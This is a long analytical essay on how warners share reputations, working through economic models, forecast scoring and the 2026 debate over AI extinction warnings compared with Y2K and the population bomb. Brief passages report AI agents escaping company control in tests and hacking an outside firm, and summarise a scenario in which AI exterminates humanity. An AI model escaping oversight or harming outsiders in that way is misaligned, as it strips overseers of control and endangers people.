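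Some warners care about being right for its own sake. If exaggerating hurts a warner's conscience or professional pride by an amount h, the warner gains from it only when g exceeds L/N + h. As the class grows, L/N shrinks toward zero but h stays the same, so a warner whose h is greater than g will be careful in a class of any size. Huck and Lünser's anonymous sellers had no public record to protect, yet they supplied high quality in 19% of sales, giving up 25p each time. Some may have hoped to meet the same buyer again, since the chance was one in four each round, so the figure doesn't measure conscience alone. It still suggests that a large class of warners would contain both careful and careless members.

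Conscience does not stop a warner from making an exaggerated claim that they sincerely believe. Incentives can still affect how hard the warner checks the claim for mistakes, but a warner who feels certain may see no reason to check.

### The opposite error

Warners can also err by keeping quiet, and strong personal accountability can encourage that error.

Suppose Brandt gains one point of standing if a warning comes true and loses four if it fails. Brandt will speak up only about dangers with at least an 80% chance of occurring. But if repairing a rusted gate benefits the town ten times as much as repairing a sound one wastes, the town would want to hear about any danger with a chance above about 9%. Brandt would keep quiet about the dangers between those two thresholds. If Brandt shared the loss equally with nine colleagues but kept the whole gain, Brandt's threshold would fall to 29%.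 Sharing a reputation tempts some warners to exaggerate, but it would also make an honest warner more willing to mention a danger that will probably not occur.

Sharing a reputation can also encourage silence. If the gates jam and the public blames all engineers for not speaking up, Brandt bears only a small part of the blame. Checking the gates and confronting their owner would have taken time and might have lost Brandt a client, so each engineer may leave the task to someone else.

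Auditors who only counted failed warnings would lead more warners to stay silent. They would do better to compare the odds a warner gave with the evidence available at the time. An engineer who gave a 10% chance that the gates would jam, and had photographs and measurements to support that figure, should pass the audit even if the gates open smoothly.

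## When a shared reputation helps, and how members police or leave the group

A personal reputation can make a warner careless too. A warner gains little from checking the next claim if everybody already believes them, or if nobody does. Neeman and colleagues found that pooling two records can reduce both problems, and that this benefit sometimes outweighs the free-riding that pooling causes.

### Coasting on a good name

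Their example is a limousine service with two drivers. One customer calls each day, and each driver is equally likely to take the job. Each driver is competent with probability μ. A competent driver can make an effort, which costs c and raises the probability of a good ride from l to h. An incompetent driver's probability is always l. Customers pay what they expect the ride to be worth, counting a good ride as 1, and they base this on results from the last two days. If the company publishes names, customers see only their own driver's results, with a gap for any day the other driver worked. Otherwise they see both results but not who drove.

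Suppose l is zero, so that only a competent driver who tries can give a good ride. One good review under a driver's own name then proves competence. Tomorrow's customer will see that review and pay the top price whatever the driver does today, so the driver is tempted not to try. If reviews don't name the driver, the same review shows only that at least one of the two drivers is competent, and another good ride would still raise the price. Over a longer period, pooling weakens the incentive to try, because a colleague's good rides can make up for a driver's own bad one.

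Which effect is larger depends on how common competence is and how much drivers care about the future. If h is 80% and 80% of drivers are competent, the model's formulas imply that pooling keeps drivers working at higher costs of effort than separate names do, as long as they value a gain next period at less than 92% of the same gain now. If only 20% are competent, that threshold falls to 34%. Where competence is rare, drivers mostly need to build a reputation, which takes time, and free-riding does more harm over longer periods.

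The other problem, giving up, arises when h is 100%. A competent driver who tries never gives a bad ride in that case, so customers take one bad review as proof of incompetence. A named driver who lapses once therefore has little reason to try again, but an unnamed driver still has some because customers don't know which of the two drivers was at fault. Here pooling is better when few drivers are competent and they are fairly impatient.

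Warners about rare dangers are impatient in the model's sense, because their next test is far off. A warner who faces a test every 20 years and discounts the future at 5% a year values a gain at the next test at 38% of the same gain now. With 80% of warners competent, pooling would then encourage care more than separate names would, but neither would encourage it much. With pooling, warners would take care only if it cost less than about 2.8% of the value of a correct warning. With separate names, the limit would be about 1.7%.

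### Too few tests to make a name

Small producers may sell so little that customers rarely learn how good any one of them is. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Economics of Collective Brands*, argue that such producers can gain from sharing a name because it gives customers more results to judge by.

Their model can apply to warners. Suppose one in ten groups of warners consists of capable people, whose warnings are right 90% of the time if they check them and 10% if they don't. Everyone in the other groups is right 10% of the time whether or not they check. The audience sees one outcome from each warner and values the next warning at the probability that it is right. The table shows the most a capable member would spend on checking.

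| Members in the group | If the group makes everyone check | If nobody enforces checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.11 |

One success raises the probability that a lone warner is capable from 10% to only 50%, which is a small reward. Two successes raise it to 90% for a pair, so a pair does better than a lone warner even if neither member can monitor the other. With three members, free-riding cancels this advantage, and a group of five does much worse than a lone warner. If the group can enforce checking, each additional member helps.

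Fishman's team cite a study of Italian wine by Castriota and Delmastro that fits this pattern. A regional brand's reputation rose with the number of bottles it produced and fell with the number of producers who shared it. They also cite a study of online hiring by Stanton and Thomas, in which employers paid inexperienced workers more if they belonged to a group with a common label than if they were independent. A newcomer such as Dunne could benefit in the same way from joining a respected group of engineers.

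The argument for a shared reputation is strongest for people whose warnings may be tested only once in a lifetime. Suppose 40 engineers each watch a different dam, and each dam has a 2% chance a year of meeting a flood severe enough to test the engineer's warning. Over a 30-year career, about 55% of the engineers would never face a test, but the group would face about 24 tests in total. The public could learn within a decade or so whether the group's methods work, though it might never learn this about most individual members.

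However, the engineers have 24 tests only because they watch 40 dams. If they all warned about the same dam, they would share a single test, and pooling their records would add nothing. People who warn about one unprecedented event also share a single test. The example also assumes that everyone in a group is equally capable, which may not be true of a group that a newspaper invented.

### When to keep names separate

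*Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022) distinguishes local players, who each affect quality in one market, from a global player, who affects it in every market. In a restaurant chain, the outlets are local and the head office is global. If only local players affect quality, separate names are better, because a common name lets them free-ride. If only the global player does, a common name is better, because the combined results from all markets show more clearly whether that player is making an effort. When both affect quality, a common name can still be better if the players are patient enough, but only up to a certain size. The local players also need more than a proportional share of the revenue to keep making an effort.

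A research institute that reviews every report before publication is a global player, and so is a team that maintains the flood model that many local warnings depend on. Sharing a name gives global players more reason to be careful. Alder, Brandt and Costa have no global player.

Fleckinger and colleagues show that the value of pooling also depends on what kind of news reaches the public. In their main model, inspectors identify only some of the good products. Members who can produce quality cheaply do so, and the others free-ride. The free-riders lower the price of every product the inspectors have not identified, which gives the efficient members a stronger reason to seek recognition from an inspector. If costs are spread evenly among producers, pooling yields more total benefit than separate names, however often the inspectors succeed.

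The result changes when only bad news comes out. A member then takes care only if the cost is no more than eμ, where e is the chance that the public discovers bad work and μ is the price members get given the group's reputation. A poor reputation therefore discourages effort, as in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's bad-news case, so a class of warners known mainly for its failures can't count on the benefits of pooling.

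### Monitoring and expulsion

Members usually know more about one another's work than the audience does, so they could do the policing themselves. But policing invites free-riding. In the earlier example of a class of 20, an author who exaggerates gains 5 and the class loses 60. A colleague could prevent this by putting 4 worth of effort into reading the draft carefully, but would save only 3, one member's share of the loss. Nobody would volunteer, although the class would be better off by 56. If all 20 members contributed 0.2 each toward a reviewer, each would gain 2.8.

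The experiment in *Sustaining Group Reputation* tested whether policing works when outsiders can't identify individuals. It varied whether players received information about group members' past transactions and whether group members could punish one another. The possibility of punishment by itself discouraged bad behaviour. Sharing information worked less reliably because it prolonged bad behaviour as well as good. A distrusted class of warners might therefore do better to start by disciplining its own members than by publicising its record.

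In a trust game, though, a player either keeps an agreement or breaks it, while colleagues reading a warning may honestly disagree about whether it exaggerates. A group that punishes members for unusual conclusions could silence an engineer who noticed something the others missed.

Expulsion is the most severe penalty a group can impose. Tirole's car manufacturer uses it to discipline workers whose names no customer knows, and it makes larger groups work better in Fishman's model. It deters members only if membership is worth keeping. In the class of 20, an author who exaggerates gains 5 but bears 3 of the damage, which leaves a net gain of 2. If the group catches half of all exaggerations, membership must be worth more than 4 for the threat of expulsion to outweigh that gain. Membership may be worth less than that in a class the public has stopped believing, so expulsion is least effective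 in such groups, even though they need it most.

Policing also requires someone to control who gets the label. An association of dam engineers can remove Alder from its register, but it can't stop the local paper from calling Alder a dam doomsayer. Like the auditors described earlier, the association would have to judge members by their evidence as well as by outcomes, which takes more work than waiting to see whether the dam holds.

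### Minimum standards

A group can also get more warners to take care by restricting who can join. Suppose the effort of taking care varies evenly across warners from 0 to 1, where 1 is the value of being fully trusted, and the public discovers 75% of careless work. In the bad-news version of Fleckinger's model, at most two-thirds of warners take care if anyone can join. If the group admits only those for whom the effort is at most 0.75, all its members can find it worthwhile to take care, which amounts to three-quarters of all warners. Excluding the others makes the group's name more valuable, so the members have more to lose by being careless.

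In practice a group can't observe how easy someone finds it to be careful, so it might instead require training, or require every warning to include odds, a date and evidence. Rules about the warning are fairer to outsiders than rules about the person, because a gatekeeper with no engineering degree could still photograph the rust and give a date.

Fleckinger and colleagues also propose a club that charges every member a fee and returns the money as a bonus for work that outside inspectors recognise as good. If the inspectors recognise a quarter of good work, a fee of 1 and a bonus of 4 would make taking care worthwhile for every member for whom it costs less than 1. But members would need the money in advance and would be tempted to fake the recognition.

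### Criticism from allies

Warners who share a cause can publicly correct one another's exaggerations, which helps the audience judge both the warnings they criticise and the ones they don't. Suppose listeners think that 44% of a class's warnings are careful, as in the distrustful equilibrium described earlier. Allies criticise 60% of the exaggerated warnings and, by mistake, 10% of the careful ones. The chance that a warning is careful then falls to 12% if allies criticise it and rises to 64% if they don't. If allies never criticised anyone, listeners could learn nothing from their silence, and the chance would stay at 44% for every warning.

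The critic loses friends and perhaps funding, while the whole class shares most of the benefit. Criticism can also spread the exaggerated claim to people who hadn't heard it. Critics may benefit personally, since a bad example can make others look better by contrast, but this possible gain gives the audience a reason to doubt their motives.

### Dated and scored forecasts

A forecast with a date and a probability makes a warner easier to trace and leaves less room to argue about what the warning meant. The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs.

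If a danger has a 10% chance of occurring, a forecaster who says 10% can expect a score of 0.09. Saying 50% raises the expected score to 0.25, but saying 0% raises it only to 0.10. Chance can obscure these differences in a short record. The expected gap between 10% and 50% reaches twice its standard error after about 9 independent forecasts of this kind, while the gap between 10% and 0% takes about 144. Scoring should therefore expose people who exaggerate much sooner than people who dismiss small risks, and an audience that relied on short records could favour complacent forecasters.

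Someone who faces one test in a lifetime won't reach even nine. They can also forecast nearer events related to the danger, such as whether a crack will widen by a centimetre before spring. These forecasts quickly build a record, which a newspaper could use for the random audits described earlier. But skill at forecasting cracks may not carry over to collapses.

### Leaving the label

A careful warner can also try to leave the group. Fleckinger and colleagues show that the members who can produce quality most cheaply always earn more under their own names. Once they leave, the next best have the same reason to go, and the group breaks up unless payments keep them in. This can happen even when the members as a whole would have been better off staying together.

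Suppose 60 members of a class of 100 are careful and right 80% of the time, while the other 40 are careless and right 30% of the time. An audience that can't tell them apart gives each warning a 60% chance of being right. If 20 of the careful members leave and the audience recognises them as careful, their credibility rises to 80%, while everyone else's falls to 55%. The average over all 100 is still 60%, so leaving has only moved trust from some warners to others, and the 40 careful members who stayed have lost some through no fault of their own. The audience still gains. If it acts only on warnings with at least a 70% chance of being right, it would have ignored all 100 members before, and now it can act on warnings from 20 of them.

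The remaining members may also change their behaviour. Fleckinger and colleagues describe a model by Kaifu Zhang in which better firms hide their country of origin. The firms that still carry the country's label then have fewer good firms to free-ride on, which can improve their quality and eventually the label's reputation.

Leaving the group helps warners only if the audience can see that they are more careful than those who stay. If careless warners can announce their departure just as easily, the audience can't use the announcement to tell who is careful.

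In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of AI companies, distanced himself from some of the other people who warn about AI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not exist in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus replied that nobody needed to worry about that scenario. He said AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks, but argued that the constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse.

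He mainly objected that he had never seen a sophisticated account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human being. He also argued that a decade of talk from "Doomers", his word for people who predict extinction, had made the leading AI companies richer, because investors put in more money with each new alarm. That is hard to verify, since investors have many other reasons to fund AI.

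Marcus separated the claim from the person who made it. He defended Coxon against false statements about his career and accepted him as a witness to what people at the two companies believe. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had confirmed that belief and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus doubted whether technical staff know enough about the wider world to judge that risk. Such criticism harms a class's reputation less than an attack on its members' honesty would, because people can still trust their other testimony.

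Marcus's own position shows that it can be unclear who a label covers. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that he had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the later one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 he listed the pause letter among the Doomers' publicity successes. A reader who remembers that he signed it might still count him among the Doomers he was criticising.

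The move doesn't seem to have lost him his audience. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* recommended his post and called him highly respected. In October, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his warning that AI would lead to deaths and that the industry could not be left to regulate itself. But he was well known long before this, and nobody can say how the press would have treated him if he had kept quiet about Coxon.

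He also wasn't abandoning a label that had lost the public's trust. Six days later, in *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) conceded that the doomer narrative was winning and quoted a poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the same post, he criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for ranking AI's dangers above those of nuclear war. Disagreeing with a popular prediction before its date arrives is better evidence of independent judgment than disowning it after it has failed.

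Some people who warn about present harms fear that other people's failed warnings will lower trust in their own. Jones (2026) argues in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay published by the campaign Pull the Plug, that repeated predictions of catastrophe leave people unsure what to believe. If that is right, those who warn about copyright theft have a reason to separate themselves from those who warn about extinction, whichever group is more careful. Separation therefore shows which danger a warner takes seriously, but the audience still has to find out how well the warner has checked it.

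Waiting will do little to settle this. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade also gives a 90% chance that humanity survives. If it does survive, that evidence would favour someone who had ruled out extinction over the forecaster by a ratio of only 10 to 9.

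## How AI warnings are grouped with Y2K, the population bomb and earlier technology fears

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction, so people who doubt such forecasts often judge them by older warnings whose dates have passed. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) opens with a quote from Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine: "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." A reader might attribute it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who had written in *Time* that week that building superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

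Pessimists Archive compares the two men on more than tone, calling both fatalists who mix with academics, think of themselves as rational and will never admit to being wrong. At 90, Ehrlich still believed he had only got the dates wrong. The essay also compares the harm caused by acting on their warnings. It blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and China's one-child policy, and predicts that a pause in AI development would cause deaths by delaying new drugs.

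In the dam example, the town used Alder's record to judge whether Brandt's next warning would be right. Pessimists Archive instead uses Ehrlich's record to predict how Yudkowsky will behave after his own warnings fail, although they had not failed by 2023. One forecast it quotes is that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. American children usually start kindergarten at five, so nobody can check it before 2027 or 2028.

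### The wave of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ..." On 11 September, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed a line from Coxon above lines from the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and from Ehrlich.

President Trump made his own comparison three days later. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported for Axios that Trump had grouped fear of AI with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, all of which he calls hoaxes. According to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026), Trump wrote on 21 September that "the same people" had once said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years.

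Columnists also compared AI warnings with other past alarms. Strom (2026) published *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* on the conservative site Hot Air. Pitcher, an Anglican priest who once worked on Y2K for the British government, wrote *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller went back to the years after the First World War. UnHerd published a case against hurried regulation under the headline *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026). Smith's *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (2026) followed in November.

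Two other essays make similar comparisons without mentioning Coxon. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, wrote *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* for CSIS. Palladium published Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* in April 2026. The table also includes Jones's October essay on "Tech Bros".

| Text | What it groups with AI warnings | Supposed common trait |
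|---|---|---|
| Pessimists Archive | The population bomb | Fatalism and refusal to admit error |
| CSIS | Famine, overpopulation, peak oil | Frightening stories that attract an audience |
| Palladium | Nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution, global warming | A path from expert speculation to popular fear |
| Basu, on Trump | Climate change, the Russia investigation, impeachments | Hoaxes by opponents |
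| Strom | Y2K, climate change, COVID | Fear that helps elites gain control |
| Pitcher | Y2K, an early internet security tool, vaccine conspiracy theories | Irrational fear |
| Mueller | World war, nuclear war, terrorism | Predictions of the end of civilisation |
| Jones | Promises about spam, the metaverse and Mars | Publicity for technology companies |

No earlier alarm appears on every list. Y2K is on two and the population bomb is on three. Mueller and Landau-Taylor both include nuclear war, but Lewis treats nuclear weapons as the only technology that really threatened humanity's existence. He thinks decades of films about nuclear war taught audiences to expect later inventions to pose the same threat. Some items on Trump's list aren't warnings.

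The pandemic comparisons contradict each other. Strom likens people who warn about AI to the officials who, in his view, used fear of COVID to control the public, whereas Pitcher likens them to those officials' fiercest opponents, who refused the vaccines and thought Bill Gates had put nanochips in them.

Writers also differ over what counts as a failed warning. Pitcher lists Y2K among technology's many apocalyptic alarms, yet he says it caused no disaster "because we were on top of it", which would mean the disaster was averted. Lewis includes a pundit's 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. A pandemic began within about a year, but Lewis counts the forecast as a needless panic because, by his figure, COVID killed 7 million people over three years.

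Some of the lists also share sources. Pitcher found his example of SATAN, a security tool that was predicted to cause chaos in financial markets, through Pessimists Archive. Mueller and Landau-Taylor both quote the British politician Stanley Baldwin's prediction that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. A reader who finds Ehrlich in three essays has learned about only one failed warner, so repetition can make the evidence look larger than it is, as with the three engineers who relied on one river survey.

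### Similar wording

The three lines that Issues & Insights printed together don't all make the same prediction, though they look alike. In 1970, Ehrlich predicted that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve during the next ten years, which is far short of extinction. Thunberg's five years are the time left to stop using fossil fuels, and she gives no date for the end of humanity.

The editorial gives Coxon's line as "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." A few sentences later, it quotes his post, which is about what the people building AI believe could happen. Coxon may have used the shorter wording elsewhere, but it makes his report of his colleagues' beliefs look like his own prediction, and therefore more similar to the other two lines.

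Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares AI warnings to apocalyptic stories because their plots are similar. These stories start with discontent with the present. A prophecy then urges people to prepare, a time of trials follows, and finally humanity's survival is at stake. An accurate warning about a very large danger would share much of this plot, since anyone giving one has to describe what is coming and urge people to prepare.

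Mueller points out that predictions of catastrophe are now worded less confidently. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving toward a nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Mueller thinks this certainty made Morgenthau less credible as the years went by. He finds people who now give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade more "cagey", because they can say they were 90% right if everyone survives. He still groups them with Morgenthau, so his category depends more on the size of the predicted disaster than on the confidence of the prediction.

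### A similar path through society

Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that popular fears of technological apocalypse develop in much the same way. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, usually with sound logic. Some of them then write vivid scenarios of how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser arguments but stating their assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenarios without the assumptions. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, even if nobody has refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor dates the surge of public concern about AI from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so on this schedule that concern would fade between about 2042 and 2052.

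The account helps explain how careful warners come to share a reputation with careless ones. In April 2025 a group called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI exterminates humanity. Critics took the title as a prediction for 2027. The group then explained in a note added to the foreword that 2027 had been its members' single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Few people who have only heard the title will know this. Landau-Taylor thinks the public is partly justified in ignoring such distinctions, because careful intellectuals are generally happy to lend their authority to the popular versions of these warnings.

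He also says that readers should judge each prediction on its technical merits, apart from how it spread. His category is narrower than "fear of new technology". He finds no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would destroy civilisation, or even in the late nineteenth century, when the worry that coal would run out hardly spread beyond intellectuals. In his account, such fear became popular only after the First World War. The Spectator Australia column *No sacred cows* instead claims that elite panic has accompanied every new technology from the printing press to television. Both could be right, but only because the column includes much smaller fears.

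The psychologist Amy Orben studied some of those smaller fears in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), which is mainly about how radio, television, video games and social media might affect young people. In Orben's cycle, a new technology worries the public, and politicians ask researchers for answers. The researchers start almost from scratch instead of building on research about the previous technology. Before they have firm results, the public has begun to worry about a newer technology. A group of warnings based on this cycle would include those about radio and smartphones but not those about famine or war.

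deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, looks for a psychological cause. He attributes the excitement about AI to dissatisfaction with modern life and to people's natural tendency to think that they live in the most important of times. Those feelings could produce extravagant hopes as easily as fears, so his explanation applies to AI's enthusiasts as well as to people who expect it to kill everyone.

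### The same people

Trump's claim that the same people made the earlier warnings is true of a few people. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* names Bill McKibben, whose 1989 book *The End of Nature* was an early popular warning about climate change. In 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Landau-Taylor adds that Ehrlich later helped lead the campaign to publicise nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause famine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which created the Doomsday Clock in 1947 to warn about nuclear war, first cited AI as a risk to humanity in 2024.

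People who distrust McKibben's view of AI because of one of his earlier climate forecasts are judging him by his own record, so this isn't a credibility spillover. Yudkowsky and Coxon did not make the older warnings on these lists, and can be linked to them only because their own warnings are similar.

Trump and Dossier treat climate change as a false alarm, but McKibben, who also compares it with AI, thinks the early climate warnings were right. He said that because people had failed to heed them, it would be smart to think AI through.

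### Suspected self-interest

Jones accuses the technology industry of "criti-hype", which he defines as exaggerated self-criticism used to promote the power of technology. On this view, an executive who says that a product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is. Pitcher suspects that people in the industry issue a new scare whenever AI drops out of the news. Messer (2026) says in the Fortune commentary *The death of humanity* that everyone who tells the extinction story is selling something. Lennard (2026) objects in the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the story draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

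Critics who suspect the motives behind AI warnings instead group them with the technology industry's failed promises. Jones's list of earlier failures includes Gates's prediction in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg's that people would soon work and shop in the metaverse, and Elon Musk's, fifteen years ago, that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. Jones counts these together with the industry's warnings about lost jobs and loss of control. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, similarly argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Grouping promises with warnings would make sense if both came from overestimating the technology, but the group would exclude Ehrlich, who had no product to sell.

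Jones says of the industry's warnings, "None of that has come to pass." Yet OpenAI had reported in late July that some of its agents escaped the company's control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Futrelle (2026) notes in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar cases. These incidents show that companies can temporarily lose control of an AI agent and that this can harm outsiders, but they don't show that any AI could kill everyone or would try to.

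Strom disputes even the limited conclusion. He argues that OpenAI's agents did what they were told to do in a defective test environment. He also suspects that someone planned the September panic and staged the incidents that led up to it, though he admits he has no direct proof. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, made a similar charge when he suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

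People who suspect that the warnings are self-interested disagree about what the companies want. Jones and Pitcher think they want attention and investment. *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (Strom, 2026), a second column published the same day, says they want regulation because it would protect them as a cartel. But Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. Regulation that hurts the companies can't also be their reward for spreading fear, so at least one of these accounts of the motive must be wrong.

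### Who counts as a doomer

Many of these critics call the people they are criticising "doomers". Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he describes as a well-funded network that includes former Biden administration officials. People given this label differ widely in how likely they think extinction is and when they expect it, although the word suggests that they share a prediction.

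Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the most likely result of building superhuman AI, and he deliberately gives no dates. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", has put the chance at between one in five and one in three, also without a date of his own. According to Jones, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a 10% chance within about ten years. Techdirt's *2024*, a critical review of that year's debate, quotes an 80% estimate from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. It also quotes Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, who doesn't expect humanity to survive the century and isn't sure it will survive the decade.

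"AI 2027" and Yudkowsky also describe the danger differently. "AI 2027" has a detailed plot, in which an AI finds people in the way of its factories and releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would pursue inhuman goals and destroy humanity in the process unless researchers align its goals with human ones on the first attempt. His argument does not depend on any particular weapon, so evidence that biological weapons could not kill everyone would undermine the plot of "AI 2027" but not most of his argument.

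People who warn about AI disagree at least as much about remedies. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky thought this far too little, and wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Leahy proposed a limit on computing power and a global "kill switch". Coxon left Anthropic because of the danger, while Hubinger shares much of his view of the danger but still leads AI safety research there.

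The label does have some basis, however. Landau-Taylor traces the most influential and organised of these activists back to Yudkowsky's work, so an error in his reasoning could affect many of them. The wider group of people who warn about AI has much less in common. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes them as "deeply divided factions", some worried about the far future, some about today's chatbots and fake videos, and some mainly about business revenue.

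If an audience judges all doomers together, it will treat forecasts of very different strength as the same mistake. Humanity's survival would be only slight evidence against a forecaster who had given extinction a 10% chance (a ratio of 10 to 9, as worked out earlier), but much stronger evidence against one who had given it 80% (5 to 1). A headline saying the doomers were wrong would damage both forecasters' reputations equally.

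The doomer label also leaves out people who give serious warnings. Strom says AI could give its owners totalitarian control over information. Jones calls the existential threat "very real", though not apocalyptic, and gives the example of a rogue AI building biological weapons. Both present their warnings as the sensible alternative to doomerism, but Jones's example is close to how the world ends in "AI 2027".

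## What became of the warnings in that group

The warnings about Y2K and in *The Population Bomb* failed for different reasons, and part of the Y2K warning was right, though critics usually list both as plain mistakes.

### Y2K

A program that stores years as two digits calculates the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from the last two digits of the current year. This gives 49 in 1999 and −50 in 2000. Loeb (2026) explains in *New Initials, Old Issues* that a system might carry on after such a result, fill a database with errors or stop working, and that it was almost impossible to predict which. Robert Bemer, a computer specialist, published the first warning in 1971, advising "extreme caution" with two-digit years. In 1979 he added that programs might fail in 2000 because the year would be ambiguous.

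By the late 1990s the forecasts ranged much more widely. The economist Edward Yardeni predicted severe economic damage. Robert Bennett, who chaired a US Senate committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect a bump in the road or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Others predicted "the end of the world as we know it", and a significant minority of the public stored water and canned food. The most frightening scenarios involved microchips inside lifts, factories and medical equipment. In 1999 The New York Review of Books estimated that there were about 50 billion such chips, and nobody could say how many would cause trouble. Australia's Treasury was calmer and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

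*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives several estimates of the cost. The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business had spent about $100 billion. Two research firms gave figures between $134 billion and $225 billion for the United States. Worldwide estimates were $320 billion and $500 billion, the higher one from a *Newsweek* journalist.

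The committee also collected reports of hundreds of failures after 1 January 2000, none of which had caused serious disruption. A ground station for American intelligence satellites failed, $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and some credit card customers paid twice. A court system in Bari, in southern Italy, erased its data for 1999. A boiler pump failed in the Russian far east, and 8,900 people lost their heating. The committee could not verify every report or confirm that the date was the cause.

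The list is probably incomplete, because companies and governments had no reason to publicise their faults. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had described many there. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett says that many people abroad were embarrassed. At least one serious failure became known only later. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

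### Was the money wasted?

The economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that most organisations should repair faults as they appeared, a policy known as "fix on failure". In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he concluded that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that prepared little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Those countries had no major failures, and small firms and schools that had done nothing reopened with few problems.

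Quiggin also thinks the events of 1999 should have settled the question. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their software had to handle dates in 2000 early. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs.

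That estimate was too confident. If the world could expect one critical failure in 1999 and two in 2000, and failures were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in 1999. If it could expect ten in 1999, that chance would be less than 1 in 20,000. The quiet year was a good reason to doubt that critical systems would fail in large numbers, but not to rule out a few failures. It also followed a great deal of repair work.

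The Senate committee admitted it was surprised by how little disruption occurred abroad. It suggested that late starters had saved time by using American tools and experience, and had done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Multinational companies had repaired their foreign sites. Many organisations had set their clocks back or kept extra staff ready to run equipment by hand.

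Quiggin replies that borrowed experience would have helped little if, as the warners said, someone had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He adds that if borrowing did work, Australia could have waited and borrowed too. The first reply is stronger for chips than for software, because one corrected program can serve thousands of users.

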